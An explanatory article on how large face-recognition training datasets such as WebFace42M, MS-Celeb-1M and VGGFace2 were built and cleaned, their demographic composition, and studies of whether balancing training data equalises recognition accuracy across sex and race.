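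Zhu and colleagues built WebFace260M to give university researchers a training set on the scale of the companies' private ones. They combined the million names on Microsoft's list for MS-Celeb-1M with 3 million from IMDb and downloaded between 25 and 200 pictures for each, with the most for the top tenth of the list. This gave them 260 million faces, far too many to check by hand. They cleaned the collection with software that improved as it went along:

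1. A network trained on MS1MV2, an already cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, computed an embedding for every face.
2. The software grouped the faces filed under each name by resemblance and kept only the largest group.
3. It compared the average embeddings of different names. It merged two names if their similarity was above 0.7, and deleted the smaller set if it was between 0.5 and 0.7.
4. A new network trained on the result and took over the first network's job, starting again from the original 260 million faces.

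WebFace42M's creators stopped cleaning the data after three rounds because a fourth no longer helped. They also removed near-duplicates and people who appear in the main benchmarks, which left 42,474,558 images of 2,059,906 people, or about 21 each. They estimate that less than 10 per cent of the labels are wrong.

The same procedure gives the clearest measure of how much cleaning helps. It cut the original MS-Celeb-1M from 10 million images to 4.9 million. On IJB-C, a benchmark of 3,531 people, the network missed 6.55 per cent of same-person comparisons when trained on the original images and 3.45 per cent when trained on the cleaned set, at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent. On IJB-A, a network trained on VGGFace2 missed about 30 per cent fewer than one trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The networks and benchmarks differ, but cleaner labels could plausibly account for most of VGGFace2's advantage,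 even if depth contributed nothing.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the same 100-layer network separately on several datasets. The last two columns give the share of same-person pairs that the network failed to match.

| Training set | People | Images | IJB-C, 0.01% false match rate | Zhu and colleagues' test, 0.001% false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaFace training set | 672,000 | 4.7 million | 10.65% | 41.58% |
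| IMDb-Face | 59,000 | 1.7 million | 6.63% | 19.07% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, uncleaned | 100,000 | 10 million | 6.55% | 19.47% |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 5.8 million | 3.97% | 5.08% |
| WebFace42M, 10 per cent | 200,000 | 4 million | 3.23% | 4.95% |
| WebFace42M, 30 per cent | About 600,000 | 12 million | 2.53% | 2.34% |
| WebFace42M, all | 2.06 million | 42 million | 2.30% | 1.58% |

The MegaFace training set did worst, although it has more people than any other dataset except the full WebFace42M. It has only seven images of each person, many of them near-identical, and more than 30 per cent of its labels are wrong. The last three rows show the effect of adding more people when the labels are mostly right, since the number of people rises tenfold while the number of photographs of each stays about the same.

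The benefit of those extra people depends on the threshold. On IJB-C, training on all of WebFace42M instead of 30 per cent of it removed about a tenth of the misses, but at the stricter threshold of the team's own test it removed about a third. Network size also mattered. A 14-layer network trained on all of WebFace42M missed 5.78 per cent on IJB-C, far more than the 100-layer network trained on a tenth of it. A 200-layer version trained on the full set ranked third among 430 entries in NIST's tests.

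According to several reviews, extra data eventually stops helping. *Deep learning and face recognition* (2019) concludes from Google's 2015 experiments that networks of that generation benefited from tens of millions of images but gained little from more. Masi and colleagues suggest this is because most people in such huge collections appear in very few photographs. Kim and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at about 42 million images or 2 million people, which is the size of WebFace42M. *LVFace* (2025) still describes WebFace42M as the largest high-quality public dataset, so outsiders have little evidence of what happens beyond that size.

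Some training sets include people who also appear in the test sets. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?*, found that MS1MV2 includes 2,009 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild and all 388 people from AgeDB-30, a test with 30-year age gaps. They retrained four methods without the overlapping people and compared them with versions trained after removing the same number of people at random. Without the overlap, the average score on five pair tests was at most 0.05 points lower. The effect may be much larger at strict thresholds, where *Contamination at the Operating Point* reports that overlap inflates accuracy by an order of magnitude. Zhu and colleagues had removed overlapping people from WebFace42M, so their comparison with MS1MV2 may understate WebFace42M's advantage.

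Recent work on artificial faces supports the idea that consistent labels matter. Earlier artificial datasets varied each invented person's pose, lighting and other attributes as much as CASIA-WebFace does, yet networks trained on them were less accurate. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) found that images labeled as one person often did not look enough like the same person, which acts like a wrong label. VFace100K and VFace300K, two large datasets made with its method, were the first artificial datasets to beat CASIA-WebFace on average across five standard pair tests.

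*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports that the newest artificial datasets match and sometimes beat real photographs. But CASIA-WebFace is now a modest standard. In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), models trained on it average 94.74 per cent on the five tests, against 97.28 for models trained on a tenth of WebFace42M. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that models trained on artificial datasets had overtaken those trained on CASIA-WebFace but could not yet compete with the best models trained on large collections of real photographs.

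## Who is in the datasets

Most of the people in the best-known face datasets are white, and most are men. Men appear in about 78 per cent of the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and common estimates of the proportion of white people in the main datasets range from about 70 to 85 per cent. Most of these figures come from outside researchers who analysed the datasets after their release, counting different things and using different labels.

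Researchers can measure a dataset's demographic composition by counting people or by counting photographs. A group's share of the people differs from its share of the photographs if it has more or fewer photographs per person than the others. The number of people from a group also matters, and it can be large even when both shares are small.

*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) gives enough detail to compare all three measures for women. MS1MV2 is the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

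| Dataset | Number of women | Share of people | Share of photographs | Photographs per woman | Photographs per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 training set | 3,477 | 40.3% | 41.4% | 372 | 355 |
| MS1MV2 | 22,499 | 27.4% | 33.6% | 84 | 63 |
| IJB-B | 854 | 46.3% | 37.0% | 30 | 43 |

IJB-B has the highest share of women among its people, VGGFace2 has the highest share of photographs showing women, and MS1MV2 has by far the most women. Every training photograph contributes to the loss, so a group's share of the photographs indicates how much a network trains on that group. The number of people in the group indicates how many different faces the network must learn to tell apart. In a benchmark, the number of people limits how precisely researchers can measure accuracy for the group.

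The MS1MV2 figures are estimates. Albiero and colleagues used software to predict the sex of the person in each photograph, and labelled someone male or female if at least 75 per cent of the predictions for that person matched. The table omits the 3,680 people who didn't meet this threshold. Even if all of them were women, the share of women would rise only to 30.5 per cent.

Age is harder to count because it can differ between photographs of the same person. VGGFace2 includes, by design, pictures of the same people when young and when older, so one person can fall into several age groups.

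### The claim that scale guarantees diversity

Guo and colleagues made no attempt to balance the list of a million celebrities behind MS-Celeb-1M. They wrote that its diversity in sex, age, profession, race and nationality was "guaranteed by the large scale" of the dataset, and contrasted it with a collection of about 500 people, for which they thought balancing the sexes by hand was unavoidable. As evidence, they reported that the people on the list have more than 2,000 professions and come from more than 200 countries and regions. (One sentence in their paper gives 2,000 countries, evidently a slip.)

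A diverse dataset could be one that includes at least a few people from every group, or one in which every group has a reasonable share. Scale nearly guarantees that every group appears. If a group makes up a share *s* of the source, and the makers pick *N* people from the source at random, the chance that they miss the group entirely is

(1 − *s*)^*N*

If people were drawn at random from the source, a group that makes up one in 10,000 of it would have a 56 per cent chance of being entirely absent from a dataset of 5,749 people, the size of Labeled Faces in the Wild. With 100,000 people, the size of MS-Celeb-1M, the chance would be about 0.005 per cent.

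Increasing a dataset's size does not raise a group's share in the same way. Suppose 5 per cent of the people in a source belong to some group. The table shows the expected results of picking people at random from that source to build datasets the size of Labeled Faces in the Wild, VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M.

| People in the dataset | Expected number from the group | Expected share | Range of the share in 95 per cent of random picks |
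|---|---|---|---|
| 5,749 | 287 | 5% | 4.4% to 5.6% |
| 9,131 | 457 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 4.9% to 5.1% |

The range is the expected share plus or minus 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*), so it narrows as the dataset grows. Now suppose the group makes up 20 per cent of the population that the makers want to cover. The gap between the dataset and this target has two parts:

dataset share − target share = (dataset share − source share) + (source share − target share)

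The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the bias of the source, which is 5 − 20 = −15 percentage points at any dataset size.

Having more people still helps, because a researcher can pick a balanced subset more easily from 100,000 people than from 5,749. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training set with about 7,000 people from each of four groups. They could get only about 5,000 Asians and 2,000 Indians even from MS-Celeb-1M, so they found the rest further down the million-name list and downloaded their photographs through Google.

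Which population a dataset should match is also a choice. Wang and Deng compare datasets with the world's population, and point out that East Asia and India have 44 per cent of it but contribute just 8 per cent of commonly used training data. A company that sells face-recognition door locks in Seoul would want a different mix from the world's.

### Measured shares

Raji and Fried found that early dataset makers reported the limits of their datasets' demographic mix surprisingly often. Such reporting became less common as datasets grew and moved to the web. They say this happened because it was no longer practical to keep track of who was in the datasets.

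Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, compared the ethnic composition of several datasets using four labels.

| Dataset | People | Caucasian | Asian | Indian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 5,749 | 69.9% | 13.2% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 74.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 15.8% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 84.5% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
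| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 14.5% |

These figures contradict the claim that larger datasets are more balanced. MS-Celeb-1M has 17 times as many people as Labeled Faces in the Wild, but its Caucasian share is higher and its Asian share is half as large. It still has more Asian people, about 6,600 compared with 760, if the percentages apply to the number of people.

Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't specify whether it counts people or photographs, or how the labels were assigned. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe 85 per cent of CASIA-WebFace's photos as Caucasian, which suggests that they counted photographs. The combined Asian and Indian share averages 7.8 per cent across the three training sets, so Wang and Deng's figure of 8 per cent probably comes from the same counts.

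Papers have continued to claim diversity without giving figures. *LVFace* describes WebFace42M, which contains 2 million people, as balanced by age and ethnicity, but it gives no percentages and mentions only Caucasian, Asian and African faces. The dataset's names came from IMDb and the same million-name list as MS-Celeb-1M, so an even balance would be surprising.

Popescu, Ştefan and colleagues (2021), in *Face Verification with Challenging Imposters and Diversified Demographics*, report that 77.5 per cent of the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild show males. For *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017), three online workers estimated the age, sex and race of each face in the dataset. The researchers averaged the three ages and took the majority answer for sex and race. According to these labels, only 209 of the 5,749 people, or 3.6 per cent, were aged 20 or under. The researchers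 added 2,466 photographs of children and teenagers from Google to make up for this.

In a notice later added to the dataset's website, Huang and colleagues warn that the dataset has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities have little or no representation. They add that it is too small to support strong statistical conclusions about subgroups. The pair test makes this problem worse, because only 29 per cent of the people have the two photographs needed for a same-person pair. If the same is true of the 209 young people, only about 61 can appear in such pairs. Huang and colleagues also say that the dataset was meant for research on verification and cannot show whether a commercial product is ready for use.

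*SynthFaces* (2026) reports the ethnic mix of the test pairs in standard benchmarks, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, as labelled by the automatic classifier FairFace. The white share ranges from 62.7 to 88.0 per cent of pairs across the benchmarks.

Cao and colleagues call VGGFace2 "approximately gender-balanced", with 59.3 per cent men. Later counts range from 58.6 to 62 per cent.

Cao and colleagues also say that VGGFace2 covers a wide range of ethnicities and has more Chinese and Indian faces than VGGFace. They acknowledge that the distribution of celebrities and public figures still limits the ethnic balance, but they don't report each group's share. In a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Analyzing Representation and Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Vinasiththamby (2026) criticises them for mentioning this limit only once, in brackets, while repeatedly mentioning the wide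 range.

Researchers have since estimated the shares several times. Vinasiththamby and *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) both use the VMER labels, made at the University of Salerno. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on removing personal attributes from face embeddings, uses its own labels for the training images.

| Estimate | Caucasian | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
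| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 74.2% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, 2025 | 76.0% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| *TEMPER*, 2026 | 77.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Vinasiththamby, 2026 | 79.4% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

The estimates for the largest group are within about five percentage points of each other, so it is safe to say that roughly three-quarters of VGGFace2 is Caucasian under these labels. For each of the other groups, the highest estimate is at least twice the lowest, which is too wide a range to tell which of them is largest.

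The two estimates based on VMER should agree more closely than they do. Vinasiththamby counted photographs, but the 2025 figures may be for people. If so, the East Asian people in VGGFace2 would have only about half the average number of photographs each. Alternatively, one of the figures may be wrong.

The age figures also come from Salerno, where researchers combined the predictions of several programs. Vinasiththamby reports that 36 per cent of the photographs show people aged 18 to 29, 33 per cent those in their thirties, 16 per cent those in their forties and 15 per cent those aged 50 or over. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so they must leave out any childhood pictures that the searches for "very young" brought in.

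Separate totals for sex and age can hide large differences in age between men and women. CelebA consists of the 202,599 CelebFaces photographs with added labels for features such as hair colour. An audit of CelebA in *Fairness is in the details* (2025) found that 73 per cent of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36 per cent of the men. A system trained on CelebA would therefore learn from few photographs of older women, even if the dataset had equal numbers of men and women.

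### Sampling frames and filters

A dataset's sampling frame is the source from which its makers draw people. Labeled Faces in the Wild used news captions, CASIA-WebFace used IMDb, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2 used Freebase, and MegaFace used the accounts of Flickr users. Researchers have mostly measured the finished datasets and inferred how the sources shaped them. To measure a source's effect directly, someone would have to label the people in it before any selection.

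Labeled Faces in the Wild has a measured male share of 77.5 per cent because most of its captions were about politicians, athletes and film stars, and men held most political offices and received most of the sports coverage. Popescu and colleagues give a male share of 58.9 per cent for MegaFace, whose photographs came from ordinary people's accounts. The gap of nearly 19 percentage points suggests that the source of the photographs matters a great deal, though differences in labelling could account for some of it.

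CASIA-WebFace has the highest Caucasian share in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Its makers left out anyone without a main photo on IMDb, which is an English-language site. Both the site and the photo requirement probably favoured actors in American and British productions, but this is also an inference. Raji and Fried describe a general shift in web datasets towards a "Western media default". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) similarly argues that CelebA reflects media conventions because it shows public figures. This would explain why so many of its women are young, although the age figures alone cannot prove it.

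MS-Celeb-1M was drawn from a list of a million names. Guo and colleagues report that the list has more women than men, and suggest that this may be because of the professions on it. The training set covers the 100,000 people on the list whom web pages mention most, and only 27 per cent of the labelled people in its cleaned version are women. The comparison is rough, but if both findings are right, keeping only the most-mentioned people removed a much larger proportion of the women than of the men.

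The comparison is uncertain because the figure for the list covers only people whose sex Freebase recorded, whereas software guessed the sex of the people in MS1MV2. Cleaning may also have removed more women than men. Still, the comparison shows how a bigger dataset could have a different composition. If its makers go further down a ranked list, they reach different people, and each group's share may rise or fall.

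Cao and colleagues, who built VGGFace2, dropped names whose search results showed several people. Guo and colleagues give Mike Smith as an example of a name excluded by such a rule. The rule could also remove many Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people, because a few surnames are very common in China, Korea and Vietnam. Cao and colleagues also dropped people who had too few pictures. The two filters together removed 98 per cent of the 500,000 names, but Cao and colleagues reported the share of men only for the finished dataset.

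MS-Celeb-1M also started from Freebase but kept people with shared names, so comparing it with VGGFace2 gives a rough check on the effect of excluding them. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the Asian share is 6.6 per cent in MS-Celeb-1M and 6.0 per cent in VGGFace2. The difference is small, so the exclusion may have mattered less than one would expect, although other differences between the datasets could have hidden an effect.

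Requiring a minimum number of photographs per person removes more people from groups with fewer pictures online. In both VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, women have more photographs each than men on average, so a stricter minimum might raise their share. But these averages cover only the people who remained after earlier filters.

Popescu and colleagues built FaVCI2D, a benchmark of well-known people chosen for geographical variety. They matched the number of people from Africa to the numbers from other regions, but could not find enough reusable pictures of African women to balance the sexes there. A larger dataset would have been less balanced, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues expected from scale.

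A face detector that misses some groups more often than others would lower those groups' share of a dataset before anyone looked at the pictures. Vinasiththamby recounts how one system failed to detect the face of the researcher Joy Buolamwini until she put on a white mask. This makes the effect plausible, but it does not show how many people were missed by the detectors used for these datasets.

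### Racial categories and who assigned them

Guo and colleagues wrote that their list covers "all the major races in the world", which they named as Caucasian, Mongoloid and Negroid. These terms come from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century racial classifications. The last two are now widely considered offensive, but "Caucasian" remains common in face-recognition papers. The three-part scheme has no obvious place for many people, including most South Asians. The paper has charts of profession, nationality, age and sex, but none of race, so readers cannot tell how many people each term is supposed to cover.

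Later researchers mostly used four racial groups, but they assigned people to them in different ways. To build a test set from MS-Celeb-1M, Wang and colleagues selected Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in Freebase. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++, a commercial program that estimates race from a photograph. They kept a person only if the program estimated the same race for most of that person's pictures, and they checked some of the uncertain images by hand.

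This mixes citizenship with appearance. A British actor with Indian parents would not count as Indian by nationality, and the software would probably not classify the actor as Caucasian or African, so the actor might end up in no group.

The VMER labels are based on people's judgement of appearance. According to Vinasiththamby, three annotators, one African American, one Caucasian Latin and one Asian Indian, each assigned everyone in VGGFace2 to one of four groups. A majority vote settled the label for 99 per cent of the photographs, and a fourth annotator, who could also look up names and backgrounds, decided the rest. The Salerno group chose annotators of different ethnicities because people tend to judge faces from their own group more accurately. None of the first three annotators was East Asian, although East Asian was one of the four labels.

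VMER's "Caucasian Latin" group includes people of European, South American, Western Asian and North African origin. TEMPER also counts Hispanic and Middle Eastern people as Caucasian when it converts another dataset's labels. FairFace, the classifier used for *SynthFaces*, has separate groups for white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. FairFace's white share and VMER's Caucasian Latin share therefore measure different things, even for the same photographs.

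Fixed groups can also leave people out of the count. *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* (2020) describes a partly automatic labelling of VGGFace2 that excluded people who did not fit its four groups. The four groups' shares add up to 100 per cent, which can give the false impression that everyone in the dataset belongs to one of them.

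Automatic labels cause a further problem for small groups. Let *s* be a group's true share, *t* the proportion of its members that a classifier recognises, and *f* the proportion of everyone else that it wrongly adds to the group. The measured share is

*m* = *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*

If a group makes up 5 per cent of a dataset, and a classifier recognises 90 per cent of its members but also wrongly includes 2 per cent of everyone else, the measured share is 4.5 + 1.9 = 6.4 per cent. This overstates the group's size by more than a quarter, even though the classifier is usually right. If both error rates are known, the true share is (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *m* is the measured share, *t* is the proportion of members recognised and *f* is the proportion of non-members wrongly included. However, the error rates may vary from one dataset to another. *Fairness is in the details* proposes statistical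 tests that allow for such labelling errors.

MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* classified faces by skin type rather than race and found that 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had lighter skin. Wang and colleagues report that 66.0 per cent of the same benchmark is Caucasian. The two figures are compatible because many people with lighter skin are not Caucasian under the four-group scheme.

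Popescu and colleagues also rejected skin colour, because people of very different origins can share a skin tone and because lighting and tanning change how it looks in a photograph. They instead grouped people by country of origin, which they considered more objective. They conceded that borders do not match ethnic groups and that many people have several citizenships or mixed ancestry. Like the other labels described here, a country taken from public records can be assigned without asking people how they would describe themselves.

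## Whether balanced data gives equal accuracy

Training a network on equal numbers of people from each group can make its accuracy more even across groups, but has rarely made it equal. Even if a dataset includes thousands of people from a group, a network trained on it may confuse them with one another more often than it confuses people in other groups.

The usual case for balancing has three steps:

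1. Some groups are rare in the training data.
2. A network makes more mistakes on a group when it has trained on few of its members.
3. Giving every group an equal share will therefore remove the difference in accuracy.

Roughly three-quarters of the faces in the best-known datasets are white. There is good evidence that face recognition is less accurate for underrepresented groups, though some of the evidence people cite concerns a different task. It does not follow that balancing the data would make accuracy equal, because rarity may not be the only cause of the errors. If a group's photographs are also badly lit, for example, balancing will not fix the lighting.

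### Tests of finished systems

*Gender Shades*, an MIT Media Lab study cited in many discussions of bias in face recognition, tested whether commercial programs classified people's sex correctly, not whether they recognised faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave the programs a set of photographs balanced by sex and skin type. According to Raji and Fried, the programs did up to 30 per cent worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

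A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category its developers fixed in advance, while a recognition system compares the embeddings of two photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that many people have used the gender results to condemn recognition systems, which the study never tested. The results were still a good reason to look for similar gaps in recognition, which Grother and colleagues did at NIST.

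Wang and colleagues had already compared recognition accuracy across four groups with Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set they drew from MS-Celeb-1M. Each group has about 3,000 people and 10,000 photographs, and the groups have similar mixes of age, sex and head angle. To stop scores from bunching near 100 per cent, the team picked 6,000 difficult pairs of photographs per group, showing either one person who looks different in each or two people who look alike. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each system judged correctly.

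| System | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 87.6 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 75.8 |
| Face++ | 93.9 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| Baidu | 89.1 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 78.0 |
| Amazon | 90.5 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Center loss | 87.2 | 81.9 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| SphereFace | 90.8 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| ArcFace, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 92.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| VGGFace2 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 83.4 |

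On average, the eight systems got about 18 per cent of the African pairs wrong and 10 per cent of the Caucasian pairs. Wang and colleagues write that every system did best on Caucasian faces, but Baidu's did slightly better on Asian ones. The two Chinese systems, Baidu's and Face++, did better on Asian faces than on Indian or African ones. The other six did worst or second worst on Asian faces.

In NIST's far larger study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US police, visa, immigration and border records. Only the police photographs had race labels. For the rest, the team used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

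The highest false match rate among the groups was often 10 times the lowest, and sometimes more than 100 times, whereas false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False match rates were two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly.

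Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, in some cases lower than for white faces. This fits the second step of the argument, since Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces. However, Grother and colleagues used the developer's location only as a stand-in for the training data. They did not train any algorithms or try to identify causes.

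### Changing the training mix

To find out whether the training data causes these gaps, researchers have to change the mix of people and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues came fairly close to this. They collected 590,000 images of 14,000 people, 3,500 from each group, and trained the same network on this set and on CASIA-WebFace. They also trained four more copies of the network, each on 7,000 people from a single group. The scores are again for the difficult pairs.

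| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 92.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Balanced, 14,000 people | 93.9 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| 7,000 people, all from the group tested | 93.7 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

The balanced set cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 8.2 percentage points to 3.3. Balance was probably not the only reason for the higher scores, because accuracy also rose on Caucasian faces, even though the balanced set has far fewer Caucasians than CASIA-WebFace. The balanced set has about a third more people, and its labels or photographs may be better.

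The last row is harder to explain this way. Each network trained only on the group it was tested on, so no group was in a minority, yet the scores still differ by 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that darker skin is harder for software to process, especially in dim light, but they did not test this. Some groups' test pairs may also be harder.

Albiero and colleagues varied the proportion of women in the training data. They trained the same network 42 times, using three losses and seven mixes each of VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. Five of the seven mixes were the same size, in both people and images. The table gives the results for the most accurate combination of dataset and loss, tested on MORPH's photographs of white people, which were taken in controlled conditions. Each score is the percentage of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.001 per cent.

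| Women in the MS1MV2 training mix | Men | Women | Men's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 |
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 |

The training mix clearly matters, since women did better than men when the network trained only on women. But equal shares did not give equal accuracy. The smallest gap came from a mix with three women for every man, and most of the narrowing came from lower accuracy for men. Women gained only 0.12 points compared with the equal mix, while men lost 0.65. (The paper's abstract attributes the smallest gap to a mix with more men, which contradicts its own tables.)

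The researchers also balanced the full datasets by removing men. Networks trained on the balanced data were still more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie at 0.01 per cent, in a test where the network failed almost completely.

The effect of removing men from the training data depended on the loss function. With VGGFace2 as the training set and the plainest loss, removing men raised women's accuracy on MORPH's photographs of African Americans from 70.1 to 84.8 per cent, and men's accuracy rose too. With the strongest combination of training set and loss, removing about 37,000 men from MS1MV2 lowered women's accuracy on the photographs of white people from 99.39 to 99.09 per cent. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews the experiments and finds no evidence that balancing the sexes in training equalises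 accuracy.

For race, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tried 89 mixes of the same four groups in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Each mix had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. They tested the networks trained on these mixes on Racial Faces in the Wild and measured unevenness by the variance of the four groups' scores (their average squared distance from the mean).

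| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the others | 73.00 | 71.77 | 79.32 | 75.15 | 74.81 | 8.24 |
| 30% Caucasian, 23.3% each of the others | 71.88 | 71.62 | 80.00 | 75.00 | 74.62 | 11.40 |

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the second row, where extra African faces reduced the variance by 39 per cent with almost no change in the mean. The gap between the best and worst groups fell less sharply, from 9.0 points to 7.6.

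The third row casts doubt on this result. Extra Caucasian faces should have made the scores less even, but they also lowered the variance. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the equal mix. The researchers appear to have trained on each mix only once, so the equal mix's higher variance may be due to chance.

They repeated their single-group experiments five times, which makes those results more reliable. A network trained only on Asian faces classified 71.8 per cent of the Asian pairs correctly, but one trained only on Caucasian faces classified 76.4 per cent correctly. In another experiment, adding more photographs of Caucasian people already in the training set improved accuracy on African faces about as much as on Caucasian ones. Accuracy on one group can therefore improve with training data from another.

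The first of these results is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' 91.3 per cent accuracy on Asian pairs after training only on Asian faces. The photographs may partly explain the difference, since Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces fill more of the picture in their Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs. Their networks were also much less accurate overall, averaging about 75 per cent with the equal mix, compared with 92 per cent for Wang and colleagues' balanced set.

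In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) kept the data fixed and changed the network. They took subsets of CelebA and VGGFace2 with equal numbers of men and women, then trained 29 network designs with various losses and settings, for a total of 355 runs. They tested identification rather than verification. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person. They measured unfairness as the difference between the average counts for men and women.

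This difference varied between designs, and overall accuracy predicted it poorly. Among runs with error rates below 30 per cent, the correlation between error and unfairness was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. On VGGFace2, the difference was 0.23 for a design the team found by automatic search and 0.38 for Swin, an existing design.

Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in network designs. Their experiment used equal numbers of men and women and still found a gap, so unequal numbers cannot be the whole explanation. But the photographs of men and women can still differ in other ways. The women in CelebA tend to be younger than the men, for example, so age could contribute to the gap. The researchers also cite earlier work that found similar gaps in untrained networks with random weights, which training data could not have caused.

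They also tried deliberately mislabelling some training photographs of whichever sex the network recognised better. For one network design trained on CelebA, this cut the gap between the sexes from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised the overall error rate from 3.25 to 5.20 per cent. As in Albiero and colleagues' results, a smaller gap was not necessarily an improvement.

Balancing helped much more in Wang and colleagues' experiment than in Albiero and colleagues' best runs. This may be because women make up a much larger share of MS1MV2 and VGGFace2 than Asian and Indian faces do of CASIA-WebFace, so there was less imbalance to correct. If so, adding people from a very rare group should help a lot at first, then less and less as the group approaches an equal share.

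### Photographs and thresholds

Image quality explains some of the missed matches. In US police photographs, taken in a standard set-up, Grother and colleagues found the fewest false non-matches among black people and more among Asians and American Indians. In lower-quality pictures from border crossings, false non-matches were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The team attributes the different results to image quality, but says the time between police photographs may also have contributed.

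NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks these differences, gives two examples of how a camera can cause them. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall and very short people from an awkward angle. Better photography would help with both, but false match rates differ widely even when the portraits are excellent.

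Researchers have also suggested that long hair and make-up make women harder to recognise. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), an earlier paper from Albiero's group, describes tests that controlled for make-up, hair over the forehead, head angle and expression. Even with these controls, the scores for same-person and different-person pairs were further apart for men than for women, which makes men easier to recognise. The same was true of networks trained on sex-balanced versions of VGGFace2 and MS1MV2.

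Another explanation is that most systems use one threshold for everybody. In this invented example, the two groups' similarity scores have the same spread, but all of group B's scores are 0.05 higher.

| Group | Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01% | 3% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.01% | 3% |

At the shared threshold of 0.50, group B has ten times as many false matches as group A but a third as many missed matches. With its own threshold of 0.55, group B has the same error rates as group A. Grother and colleagues cite a similar pattern in practice, from a study of US police photographs led by the Florida Institute of Technology. Four algorithms produced more false matches for African Americans than for Caucasians, but fewer missed matches.

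Most academic studies fix the false match rate and compare missed matches, which hides this effect. Albiero and colleagues seem to have done so, since they report both sexes' accuracy at a false match rate of 0.001 per cent. We therefore can't learn much from their results about how many more false matches women would get from a system with a single threshold. Setting a threshold for each group would require the system to know everyone's group, and Grother and colleagues reject the related idea of a threshold for each user. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false matches in every group, but the system would miss more true matches.

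The size of the gap also depends on which strangers a test compares. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which pairs of strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs. A test that uses random pairs can therefore suggest a much lower false-match rate than a system would have in a search through people who resemble one another.

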